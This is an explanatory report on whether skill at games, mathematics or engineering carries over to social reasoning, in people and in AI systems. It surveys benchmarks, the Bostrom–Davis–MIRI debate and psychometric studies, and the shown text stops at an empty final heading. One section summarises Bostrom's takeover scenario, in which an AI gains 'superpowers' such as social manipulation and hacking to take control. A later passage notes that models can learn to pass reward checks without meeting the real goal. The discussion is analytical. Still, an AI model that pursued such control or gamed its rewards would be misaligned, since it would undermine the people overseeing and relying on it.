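# Does skill in one domain predict skill in others? Games, engineering and social reasoning in people and AI systems

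## What the question asks

Psychologists have long asked whether skill in one domain predicts skill in others. For example, they ask whether strong chess players also reason well about other things, and whether learning chess improves anything besides chess. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked the same question about programs, whose abilities can be much more uneven than any one person's.

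The chess program Stockfish is an extreme case of skill in a single domain. Its developers state that it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and on the best machines it searches over 500 million positions a second. The current release, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. The developers trained its neural network on hundreds of billions of chess positions, and it plays only ordinary chess and Fischer Random, a variant with a shuffled starting row. If a user gives version 19 an invalid board position, it prints an error and shuts down.

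Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic, is nearly the opposite. The product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a single model for coding, finance and the sciences, and the same model holds a conversation. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Anthropic's rival OpenAI makes a similar product, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its announcement gives the model's score on a very hard mathematics test (98%) and also shows it working on a circuit board and a US tax form.

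Engineers can join the two kinds of program. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a hybrid model that three Princeton researchers released in October 2026. A board-reading network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero processes the position, and a small language model turns the network's output into a move with written reasons. Queen rates 2697 Elo, which is grandmaster strength, and the engine's network alone rates 2987. Without the network, the language model rates 514, a beginner's rating, and lost all 32 of its games. This was a harsh test, because the language model had learned to rely on the network, and the model was small. Still, anyone who watched Queen play and explain its moves could easily have misjudged which part supplied the chess skill.

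### Domains and kinds of task

This report compares skill in three domains. Game search means choosing a move by exploring possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. A typical task is finding the winning move in a chess endgame. Engineering, or technology design, means working out a device or process that does a job within limits of cost, materials and safety, such as a car gearbox that weighs a tenth less than the old one and lasts as long. Social modelling means inferring what others believe, want and will do, and acting on it. For example, a buyer might work out that a supplier is short of cash and time an offer accordingly.

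Across these domains, tasks differ in how anyone can tell whether the work is good. A closed problem has fixed rules, a known goal and an outcome that a machine can check. Chess and formal proof both qualify, which is why mathematics appears beside chess in so much of the AI evidence. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the raw proof. None of these checks required anyone to understand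 the argument, and the two communities said they looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas.

An open-ended task is one whose goal, options or standard of success are partly undefined or slow to confirm. Most social modelling is open-ended, because other people's beliefs are hidden and people react to what one does. Engineering is partly open-ended. A simulator can check in minutes whether a gearbox's teeth will survive a given load, but it may take years to find out whether a factory can make the gearbox cheaply, and someone has to decide that a lighter gearbox is worth having. The research institute Epoch AI has assembled open-ended tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes judging AI models on these tasks by the standards the institute applies to human work.

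Even a single domain is a rather broad category. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He called the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that the models beat all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they did, he argued, their speed would have led to far more results. He expected his remarks to date quickly, but the general point, that "good at mathematics" may cover some kinds of mathematics and not others, will probably last longer than the particular gaps in the models' abilities.

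### How developers train and test language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The procedure is the same for chess transcripts, repair manuals and novels, so it does not target any one skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* says that when language models were first taking off, pretraining alone was overtaking specialised programs on one language task after another.

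The next stage of training is supervised fine-tuning. The network still predicts the next token, but it now trains on a curated set of questions paired with the kind of reply the developers want. This makes the model more likely to answer a question than to follow it with more questions.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times and an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt. Training then makes the accepted attempts more likely. The check may be a proof checker, a known numerical answer or a suite of software tests. Because it needs such a check, the method is much easier to apply to mathematics and code than to negotiation. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest that this method and supervised fine-tuning may make a model's abilities more uneven by pushing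 performance up towards specific targets, while more or different pretraining data might even them out. They did not test either possibility.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score means little if the model saw the answers in training, so good practice is to use a held-out test, whose tasks the developers kept out of the training data. To test whether skill carries over to another domain, the whole skill being tested has to be missing from training, not just the particular questions. Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise along with scores on other benchmarks. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot say what would count as unusual.

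Benchmarks are also biased towards closed problems. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often stick to tasks that are easy to grade and often calibrate them to earlier AI systems instead of people. They also note that developers sometimes train their systems specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

Someone who says that skill A predicts skill B may mean any of three things. The first is *correlation*, which means that across a group of systems, those better at A are also better at B. The second is *transfer*, which means that improving a system at A also improves that system at B. The third is *level*, which means that a system at human level in A is at or near human level in B.

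People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true when another is false. If skill A correlates with skill B, then B correlates with A, whereas transfer can run in only one direction. Training on mathematics might help a model negotiate even if training on negotiation did nothing for its mathematics. Stockfish's latest 44-point gain did not transfer at all, because the program has no second skill to improve.

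An invented example shows how correlation can hold while level fails. The scores are out of 100.

| | Mathematics test | Negotiation test |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 10 |
| Model Q | 70 | 20 |
| Model R | 95 | 30 |
| Experienced human professional | 60 | 60 |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, so someone who knew only their mathematics scores could rank them correctly at negotiation. The correlation coefficient is 0.999, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. But Model R scores 35 points above the professional at mathematics and 30 points below at negotiation, so its mathematics score of 95 does not justify using it to negotiate. The gap between a model's two scores also grows as the models improve, from 30 points for P to 65 for R.

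Something like this pattern appears in real data. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems and found profiles of broadly the same shape at different overall heights. Language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, and action planning and instrumental reasoning among the weakest. Better systems were better at most things, and they largely kept the same weak spots. (Whether social cognition really is a strength is in dispute. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists understanding the minds and feelings of humans among the things that current models find difficult.)

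The table also doesn't show whether skills transfer. The maker of Model R may have found that mathematics training improved all of the model's skills, or may have trained the model separately on negotiation. Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a "contingent" world, where developers must do unrelated work for each ability and do it because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. This is the main reason to distinguish correlation from transfer, since one would expect a strong correlation across models whether skills transfer or companies simply train for everything at once.

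Different studies are therefore needed for different claims. For correlation, researchers collect scores from many systems, or many people, and see which rise together. The fit is close but imperfect even among the leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 170 points to some lower figure on mathematics—

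170 being a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index—but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

The natural way to test transfer is a training experiment, in which researchers take two copies of a model, train one on A, and test both on B. The other copy shows how well the model does on B without training on A. In related work, engineers rebuild a game-search program for another job, which tests whether the method carries over, not whether a trained system does.

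To compare their levels of skill, people and models have to do the same tasks. Morris and colleagues express the result as a z-score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so z = 1.99, or roughly the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z = −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles. These scores depend heavily on which people the model is compared with, and the mathematics comparison is with experts, a higher standard than the general public. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) made a broader comparison, across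 ten domains from a standard theory of human abilities, and likewise found a highly uneven, or "jagged", profile.

AI models look less capable on open-ended work than their rankings suggest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best models were winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but that none of six models could yet automate 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two leaders scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capability index, and again none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI is a specialist employer, so a model could fall short of that standard and still do better than most people would.

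### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, often treat success at closed problems as a sign of progress elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving the great prize problems of mathematics as one of the signs that it was time to panic. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that the signs have now come and that he has no patience with people who keep asking for a new one. How much the mathematics should change a forecast depends on which of the three claims is true. If skills transfer strongly, a model that improves at proofs should soon improve at designing machines and dealing with people, without anyone working on those abilities. If skills do not transfer strongly,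 Epoch AI still expects broad progress, but only while developers can afford to pay for each improvement. The level of skill affects timing, because AI cannot take over a job while it falls short at an essential part of it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the newest Claude "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out the physical world, other people and most actual jobs.

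## Arguments that skill should or should not carry over

Long before there were language models to test, writers on AI were arguing about whether skill in one domain carries over to others. Because they were mostly discussing imagined systems, their disagreements depend on their premises, and later evidence can support or undermine each one separately.

### The case for carry-over

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimization. Optimization here means steering events towards the few outcomes one prefers, as a strong chess player steers the game towards a win. Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses. "Cross-domain" means that the system can optimize in fields that are new to it. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch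 both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

One argument for carry-over is that people did not evolve to play chess or write software, yet they learn to do both. They must therefore have some ability that works in any environment orderly enough to learn about. A machine with more of that ability would be better than people at both designing machines and dealing with people.

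This conclusion applies only to machines that already have the general ability, and skill at chess is not evidence of that ability. Yudkowsky grouped Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, with the bee and the beaver because it did nothing outside its own domain.

A comment in *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, an online discussion, describes what the world might look like if no general ability existed. Animals' abilities would differ much more from species to species, people would generalise worse, and an octopus might often do things that worked out well for reasons no human could follow. These predictions are a reasonable test of whether people have a general ability. For machines, a system that learned new closed problems very quickly but learned everything else no faster than its predecessors would count against the claim.

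The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument further in *Superintelligence* (2014) and considered which abilities would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group, lists his six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The list does not include chess or theorem-proving. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Social manipulation depends on social modelling, and technology research includes engineering.

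Bostrom did not assume that an AI would start with all six. He distinguished a system's direct reach, which is what it can already do, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do after building the skills or systems required. He used the distinction to compare a mind faster than a human one, a collective of many minds, and a mind of better quality. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises his view that these would excel at different tasks but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Bostrom similarly claimed that an AI that was very good at AI research might begin with no social skills and build some, and he included "empathy, political acumen" among the abilities it could add.

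An AI can gain new skills by improving itself only if it starts with a skill that produces others, such as programming rather than chess. It also needs a way to tell whether its latest version is better. For social skills, that may require a lot of practice with real people, which takes time however fast the AI thinks.

Skill at trading might also lead to other skills by way of money. One member of the reading group worried that a trading program could win a large share of the world's wealth, which its owners could spend on research into more general AI. Another replied that people would shut down the stock markets first. Bostrom's claim would look doubtful if an AI already excellent at AI research failed to improve its social skills after trying for a long time with a lot of computing power.

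### The case against

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected that the book treats intelligence as a quantity with a single value. Bostrom wrote differential equations for this quantity, and Davis thought the prediction of a rapid rise past human level depended rather strongly on treating intelligence this way. Davis also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

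If intelligence has no single value, a rise in one ability does not by itself imply a rise in the others, though Davis didn't say outright that abilities can change independently. He also gave an example of two abilities that probably go together. An AI could hardly be a master manipulator without understanding what people consider moral, because coming across as amoral would put it at a great disadvantage.

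In its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, readily gave up the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. It expected advanced AI to specialise, for example by learning electrical engineering before impressionist painting, since engineering helps with a wider range of goals. It saw no obvious reason why AI would have a number as informative as g, the general factor in human test scores. It also noted that Bostrom himself had warned against reading much into a test score. An AI with an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, might only be able to "solve typical intelligence test questions with superhuman efficiency but not much else".

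MIRI's main point was that rapid self-improvement does not require a single quantity. It cited a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that begins with programming ability: a system that programs better than people do can create a system that programs better still. A toy model shows what this leaves open. Let P be an AI's programming ability and S its social ability, and suppose that they change over time as follows:

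dP/dt = aP and dS/dt = bP

If a is positive, programming ability grows exponentially. Social ability grows with it only if b is also positive. If b is zero, the AI can become a superhuman programmer while its social ability stays where it started. Chalmers in effect assumed a positive b, since he thought it reasonable that programming ability would correlate with various reasoning abilities. MIRI left open whether the other abilities might "lag far behind".

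The two sides were therefore closer on carry-over than the tone of the exchange suggests. MIRI was right that programming ability could rise rapidly without any single quantity called intelligence, but whether other abilities would rise with it depends on b, which neither side had measured. Davis's objection would lose much of its force if one number predicted most of what each new AI system could do, including on tasks nobody had trained it for. It would count against Chalmers's version if programming ability rose enormously while other abilities barely improved.

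*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, makes the related criticism that Bostrom shifts between three senses of "intelligence": the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that people do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. The essay rates how plausible his main predictions are under each sense. If intelligence means doing most human cognitive tasks, it considers an AI very likely to have all the superpowers Bostrom describes but highly unlikely to improve rapidly, because the AI would have so many separate skills to work on. If intelligence is a single quantity, the essay considers rapid improvement likely and the full set of superpowers highly unlikely. It also considers the full set highly unlikely if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning.

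The ratings are one person's judgement, but the criticism is a good one when applied to carry-over. If "intelligent" means matching people at nearly everything, then an intelligent AI has social skill by definition, not because skill carried over from another domain. If it means being good at planning, someone still has to explain how that would make an AI persuasive. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few abilities, such as knowing how to learn, might account for most of the others. The criticism would be considerably weaker if a strong planner with no training on human behaviour proved persuasive.

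Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject any single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so any overall score depends on someone's choice of weights. In the earlier invented example, Model R scored 95 in mathematics and 30 in negotiation, while the professional scored 60 in both. Model R's overall score is 62.5 if the tests count equally, which is above the professional's 60, but it drops to 46.25 if negotiation counts for three quarters of the total.

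Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics should not dismiss an AI over one bizarre mistake, and enthusiasts should not infer broad ability from one good test result. This doesn't show that abilities are unrelated, since different quantities can still be correlated, as height and weight are. They say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak, so strong correlations across very different AI systems and tasks would undercut much of their case.

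In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished success at particular tasks from the ability to adapt to new ones. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knows at the start and how much practice it gets. If two programs reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after a billion, they are equally skilled at chess, but the first is more likely to learn negotiation quickly. Even if Stockfish were able to learn other things, it trained on so many positions that its rating would be weak evidence of how fast it could learn them. Chollet's distinction would matter less in practice if the most skilled systems, however much training they had needed, also needed the least practice at unrelated tasks.

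The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any very powerful general ability exists. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he argues that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. His evidence comes mostly from outside AI. In industry and education, he says, most of the value lies in a large number of specific tools, and most innovation consists of small improvements to them. He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern unless someone gives a reason it should differ.

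Hanson also explains human breadth differently from Yudkowsky. He reads the research as showing that an individual human without culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee. People are much better at copying one another, which lets them accumulate techniques over generations. On this view, the person who builds a honeycombed dam is mostly using inherited engineering. A machine that reasons very fast might therefore lack the specific knowledge a job requires. Hanson also makes this point in the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023).

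In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson says he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. Pretraining is plausibly such an innovation, since one procedure gave language models a very wide range of skills. But the models gained those skills by absorbing an enormous amount of specific content that people had written down, which Hanson can reasonably claim as support. His prediction in the same interview that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks far too slow, but his account of where competence comes from is harder to dismiss.

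### Chess, turbines and negotiation

Hanson recalls that in the 1960s people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. He says experienced researchers look at a success such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and list the assumptions that made the problem easier. The table compares chess with designing a jet engine turbine and negotiating a supply contract on five properties that cover most such assumptions.

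| | Chess | Turbine design | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Complete and short | Well-understood physics, less predictable materials and manufacturing | Few, and either side can raise new issues |
| Cheap simulator | Exact and almost free | Approximate, and expensive when accurate | Role-play of uncertain realism |
| Clear score | Win, draw or loss | Several measures that conflict, such as efficiency, weight and cost | A clear price, but no record of what the other side would have accepted |
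| Fast feedback | Minutes or less | Minutes to hours for a simulation, years for wear in service | Days or weeks for a deal, years for its consequences |
| Opponents or users who adapt | Yes, within the rules | Slowly, as customers and competitors respond | Yes, during the conversation itself |

A chess program can use the rules to compute exactly what position each move would produce, so it can look far ahead without accumulating errors. Engineers know the equations that govern gas flowing past a turbine blade, but solving them in full detail usually takes too much computation, so they use approximations. A program that searches thousands of designs for the best score will tend to find designs that exploit the errors in those approximations. Negotiation is even harder to simulate, because the simulator has to include a realistic model of the other party. To build a good simulator, a developer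 already needs much of the social modelling that the program is supposed to learn from it.

A negotiator may never learn exactly how well they did. A buyer who talks a supplier down from £100,000 to £90,000 may never find out that the supplier would have taken £80,000. A turbine designer usually does learn how well a design works, but slowly, because a blade may have to last for thousands of hours in very hot gas and faster thinking does not speed up the wear. MIRI conceded a similar point to Davis, saying that if a scientific breakthrough first required a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might limit an AI more than its thinking speed.

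Turbine design is easier than chess in one respect, because no opponent adapts to the designer's choices. A chess opponent adapts, but only by making legal moves, and a program can practise against copies of itself. A supplier negotiating with an AI can lie about a deadline, bring in a rival buyer or learn to recognise the AI's usual tactics. A negotiating method that worked last year may fail this year because people have got used to it.

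The comparison suggests that methods from chess should carry over more easily to turbine design than to negotiation, and mainly to the parts of turbine design that can be simulated well. The comparison would be a poor guide if game-playing methods worked about as well on open negotiations with real people as on simulated design problems.

### Whether training needs an automatic check

Several of these properties also affect how developers can train a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as domains that suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These domains consist mostly of closed problems. The verifiability argument is that training improves performance on tasks whose results developers can check automatically, so AI will advance much faster on closed problems than on others.

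The guide gives the quantity that this kind of training tries to minimise, which in simplified notation is:

L(θ) = −E[verify(y, y\*)] + β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, y for its answer and y\* for the reference answer. The verify function scores the answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over many questions and attempts. Minimising the first term therefore means getting more answers accepted. The second term measures how far the model, π_θ, has drifted from π_ref, the version it started from, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Without a verify function, only the penalty remains, and leaving the model unchanged minimises it.

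Being able to check answers also helps after training. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is about 1 − e^(−pk), a formula that appears in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). If a model finds a correct proof once in 100 tries on average, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 tries, and a proof checker will identify it. Negotiation plans have no equivalent checker, so someone with 500 of them has to guess which one is good.

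*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) adds that checking an answer often takes far less work than producing one, and that flattery can't change a proof checker's result. But it also notes that researchers don't yet know how to express empirical claims, such as the claim that a drug target is promising, in a form that a proof checker can handle.

If the verifiability argument is right, even proving the Riemann Hypothesis would be weak evidence about an AI's ability to negotiate. The argument assumes that what a model learns on checkable tasks mostly doesn't carry over to other kinds of tasks. Training experiments can test this assumption. If extra training on mathematics alone made a model much better at negotiating, that would be strong evidence against it.

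Others reply that developers can find checks for softer skills too. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often easy to write checks that catch errors even when full correctness is hard to verify. A program can reject a turbine blade that would melt, or a contract that exceeds the buyer's budget, even if nobody knows what the best blade or contract would be. Where the requirements are hard to formalise, the paper uses a language model to look for specific errors, which is easier than certifying that an answer is right.

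Developers can also use a rubric, a list of specific points that a grader checks each answer against. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work that used rubrics to extend this kind of training to medical reasoning and scientific questions, with consistent gains over asking a model for one overall judgement. For social skills, developers can use the payoffs in a game with fixed payoffs as the score.

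A model may learn to pass these checks without achieving the goal they stand in for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that a reward can be automatic, cheap to run and repeatable, yet still easy to exploit. It rates the gap between check and goal as small for mathematics with exact answers, and large for web searching and badly designed web tasks. In a negotiation, an AI could stay within budget, remain polite and say nothing false, but still miss out on most of the money it could have gained.

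The reply is therefore more convincing for engineering, where a list of possible faults can cover much of what matters, than for negotiation, where success depends on what the other party privately thinks. It would be doubtful for both if models' rubric scores kept rising while independent experts saw no improvement in their designs and the people they negotiated with saw none in their negotiating.

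## Evidence from people: correlations and training

Davis and MIRI disagreed about whether one ability would rise with another in machines that did not yet exist. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century, using correlations and training experiments.

### The positive manifold and g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same with almost every test of mental ability they tried. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the scores correlate positively, the positive manifold. Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined results from 60 articles on broad mental abilities and found that the average correlation between abilities was between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model.

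Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, g, a single statistical dimension that all the tests share. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is:

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here λ_i is the test's loading, meaning how strongly it reflects g, and e_i covers everything else, including luck on the day. If the scores are in standard units and the e terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. Most now add a middle layer of more specific abilities, such as memory and numerical reasoning, between g and the tests. The equation summarises a pattern in the scores and would fit equally well whether or not g corresponded to any one thing in the brain.

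A real correlation can still be of little use for predicting what one person can do. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Chess skill and mental ability have an average correlation of 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. If a player is two standard deviations above her group's average at chess, the best guess is that she is 2 × 0.24 = 0.48 standard deviations above its average on a reasoning test. That is about 7 points on the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. The typical error of this guess is 15 × √(1 − 0.24²), or 14.6 points, compared with 15 points for guessing the group average without knowing her chess skill.

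Even when the correlation is much stronger, people with an extreme score on one ability rarely have an equally extreme score on another. At a correlation of 0.52, the bottom of Bryan and Mayer's range, people who are one in 10,000 on one ability (3.7 standard deviations above average) should average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on another, which is roughly the top 3%.

### Chess skill and general ability

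Chess suits this kind of research because players have objective ratings. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), 0.22 with acquired knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. When they sorted the tests by content instead, the correlation was strongest for numerical ability (0.35) and weakest for visuospatial ability (0.13), which is a little surprising for a board game.

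The six correlations from full IQ tests seem at odds with the other results. They averaged only 0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. This low average was largely due to a single group of elite young players, whose correlation was −0.51. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24.

These correlations are small, given that many people treat skill at chess as a sign of genius. Practice probably accounts for some of the remaining variation, and starting age may as well. Burgoyne and colleagues cite earlier research in which players who took up chess by the age of 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later. Early starters may differ from late ones in other ways, though.

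Chess players score higher than other people in overall cognitive ability, on average. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), put the difference at half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chess player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time.

The correlation seems to shrink as players improve. Burgoyne and colleagues found that fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. These figures give some support to the psychologist Anders Ericsson's earlier argument that experts acquire specialised mental methods that gradually let them get round the limits of their basic abilities.

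Another possibility is range restriction, where a correlation looks weaker because everyone in the sample is similar. Burgoyne told Medical Xpress (2016) that strong players all tend to be fairly bright. He compared them with the world's best basketball players, among whom height has essentially no correlation with points scored. Height helps in basketball, but almost everyone who reaches that level is already tall.

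A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

r_corrected = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group and u is the spread of scores in the wider population divided by the spread in the group. Burgoyne and colleagues report that ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, against 200 for the Elo system, so u is 1.35. The formula raises the ranked players' correlation from 0.14 to 0.19, still well below 0.32. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences between the groups. The ranked group included all the adults but only a minority of the young players. Researchers also measured skill differently, using ratings for the ranked players and a chess test for almost all the unranked ones. A test of finding good moves may have more in common with a reasoning test than years of tournament results do.

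### Early test scores and later patents

For engineering, the best evidence comes from long-term studies of talented children. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, gave 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam that most people take at 17 or 18. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) explain in *Intellectual Precocity* that the early age was important because by 17 nearly all of these children would have scored close to the maximum. The test itself would then have restricted the range of scores and hidden the differences between the children.

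*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 adolescents in the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. It compared people with the same level of degree, because high scorers might have produced more patents and papers simply by being more likely to get a doctorate. In these comparisons, people with higher SAT mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

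The differences are large among the highest scorers. Lubinski and Benbow describe 320 people from the study who scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. About three decades later, 15% of them held at least one patent, compared with 9% of a similar group of 259 from a Duke University programme and about 1% of the general population.

SAT mathematics questions are closed problems, so these results are good evidence that people who are skilled at closed problems tend to succeed later at much more open-ended work. However, the studies do not show that practising the questions makes children more likely to become inventors. A patent is also a crude measure of engineering skill, because it certifies that an idea is new but gives little evidence that anyone can make the product cheaply or wants to buy it.

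Mathematical ability is also only part of what inventors are good at. *Creativity and Technical Innovation* (2013), by Harrison Kell and colleagues, examined 563 talented 13-year-olds who had taken the SAT and tests of spatial ability. It tested how well their scores predicted who would hold patents, and who would have published in each of three groups of academic fields, more than 30 years later. The two SAT scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance among these outcomes, and spatial ability added 7.6%. Lubinski and Benbow report that the future patent holders had been stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while those who later published in the humanities and social sciences had been stronger in verbal ability. The analysis compared types of achievement, so the percentages do not measure how likely a given child is to succeed.

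Even the most gifted children had uneven abilities. Some children in the top one in 10,000 for mathematics had even more impressive verbal scores, while others had verbal scores only around the cutoff for the top 1%. That is a big gap by human standards, but the weaker ability is still excellent.

### Whether abilities separate at the top

Spearman also proposed that different abilities are less strongly correlated among abler people, a claim psychologists now call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, a high score on one test predicts a person's other abilities less well than a low score does.

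Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, analysed 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that, as the law predicts, both the average correlation between tests and the tests' loadings on g fell as ability rose. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, describe an earlier study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, in which researchers split the children by verbal reasoning score and looked at seven other tests. A single dimension accounted for 43.6% of the variance in those tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If every pair of tests correlated equally, the correlations would be about 0.34 and 0.26 respectively.

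Sorjonen and colleagues suspect that the law may be a statistical artefact. If a test is too easy, for instance, able people bunch together near the top, which changes the statistics used to test for the law. The team looked for two signs of the law in 2,469 subsamples of data on intelligence, reaction times, Olympic decathlons and incomes. Both signs were statistically significant in only 1.3% of cases, after weighting for sample size. However, when one sign is stronger, the other tends to be weaker, so it may be hard to confirm the law this way even if it is true.

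*Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) reports results for British twins aged 7, 9 and 10. The results leaned in the direction Spearman predicted at every age, but the differences between abler and less able children were mostly not significant, even with samples of 800 to 4,000. If the effect exists, it is probably modest. All of these data come from within the human range, so it would be rash to conclude from them that abilities far beyond that range must be independent of each other.

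### Understanding people

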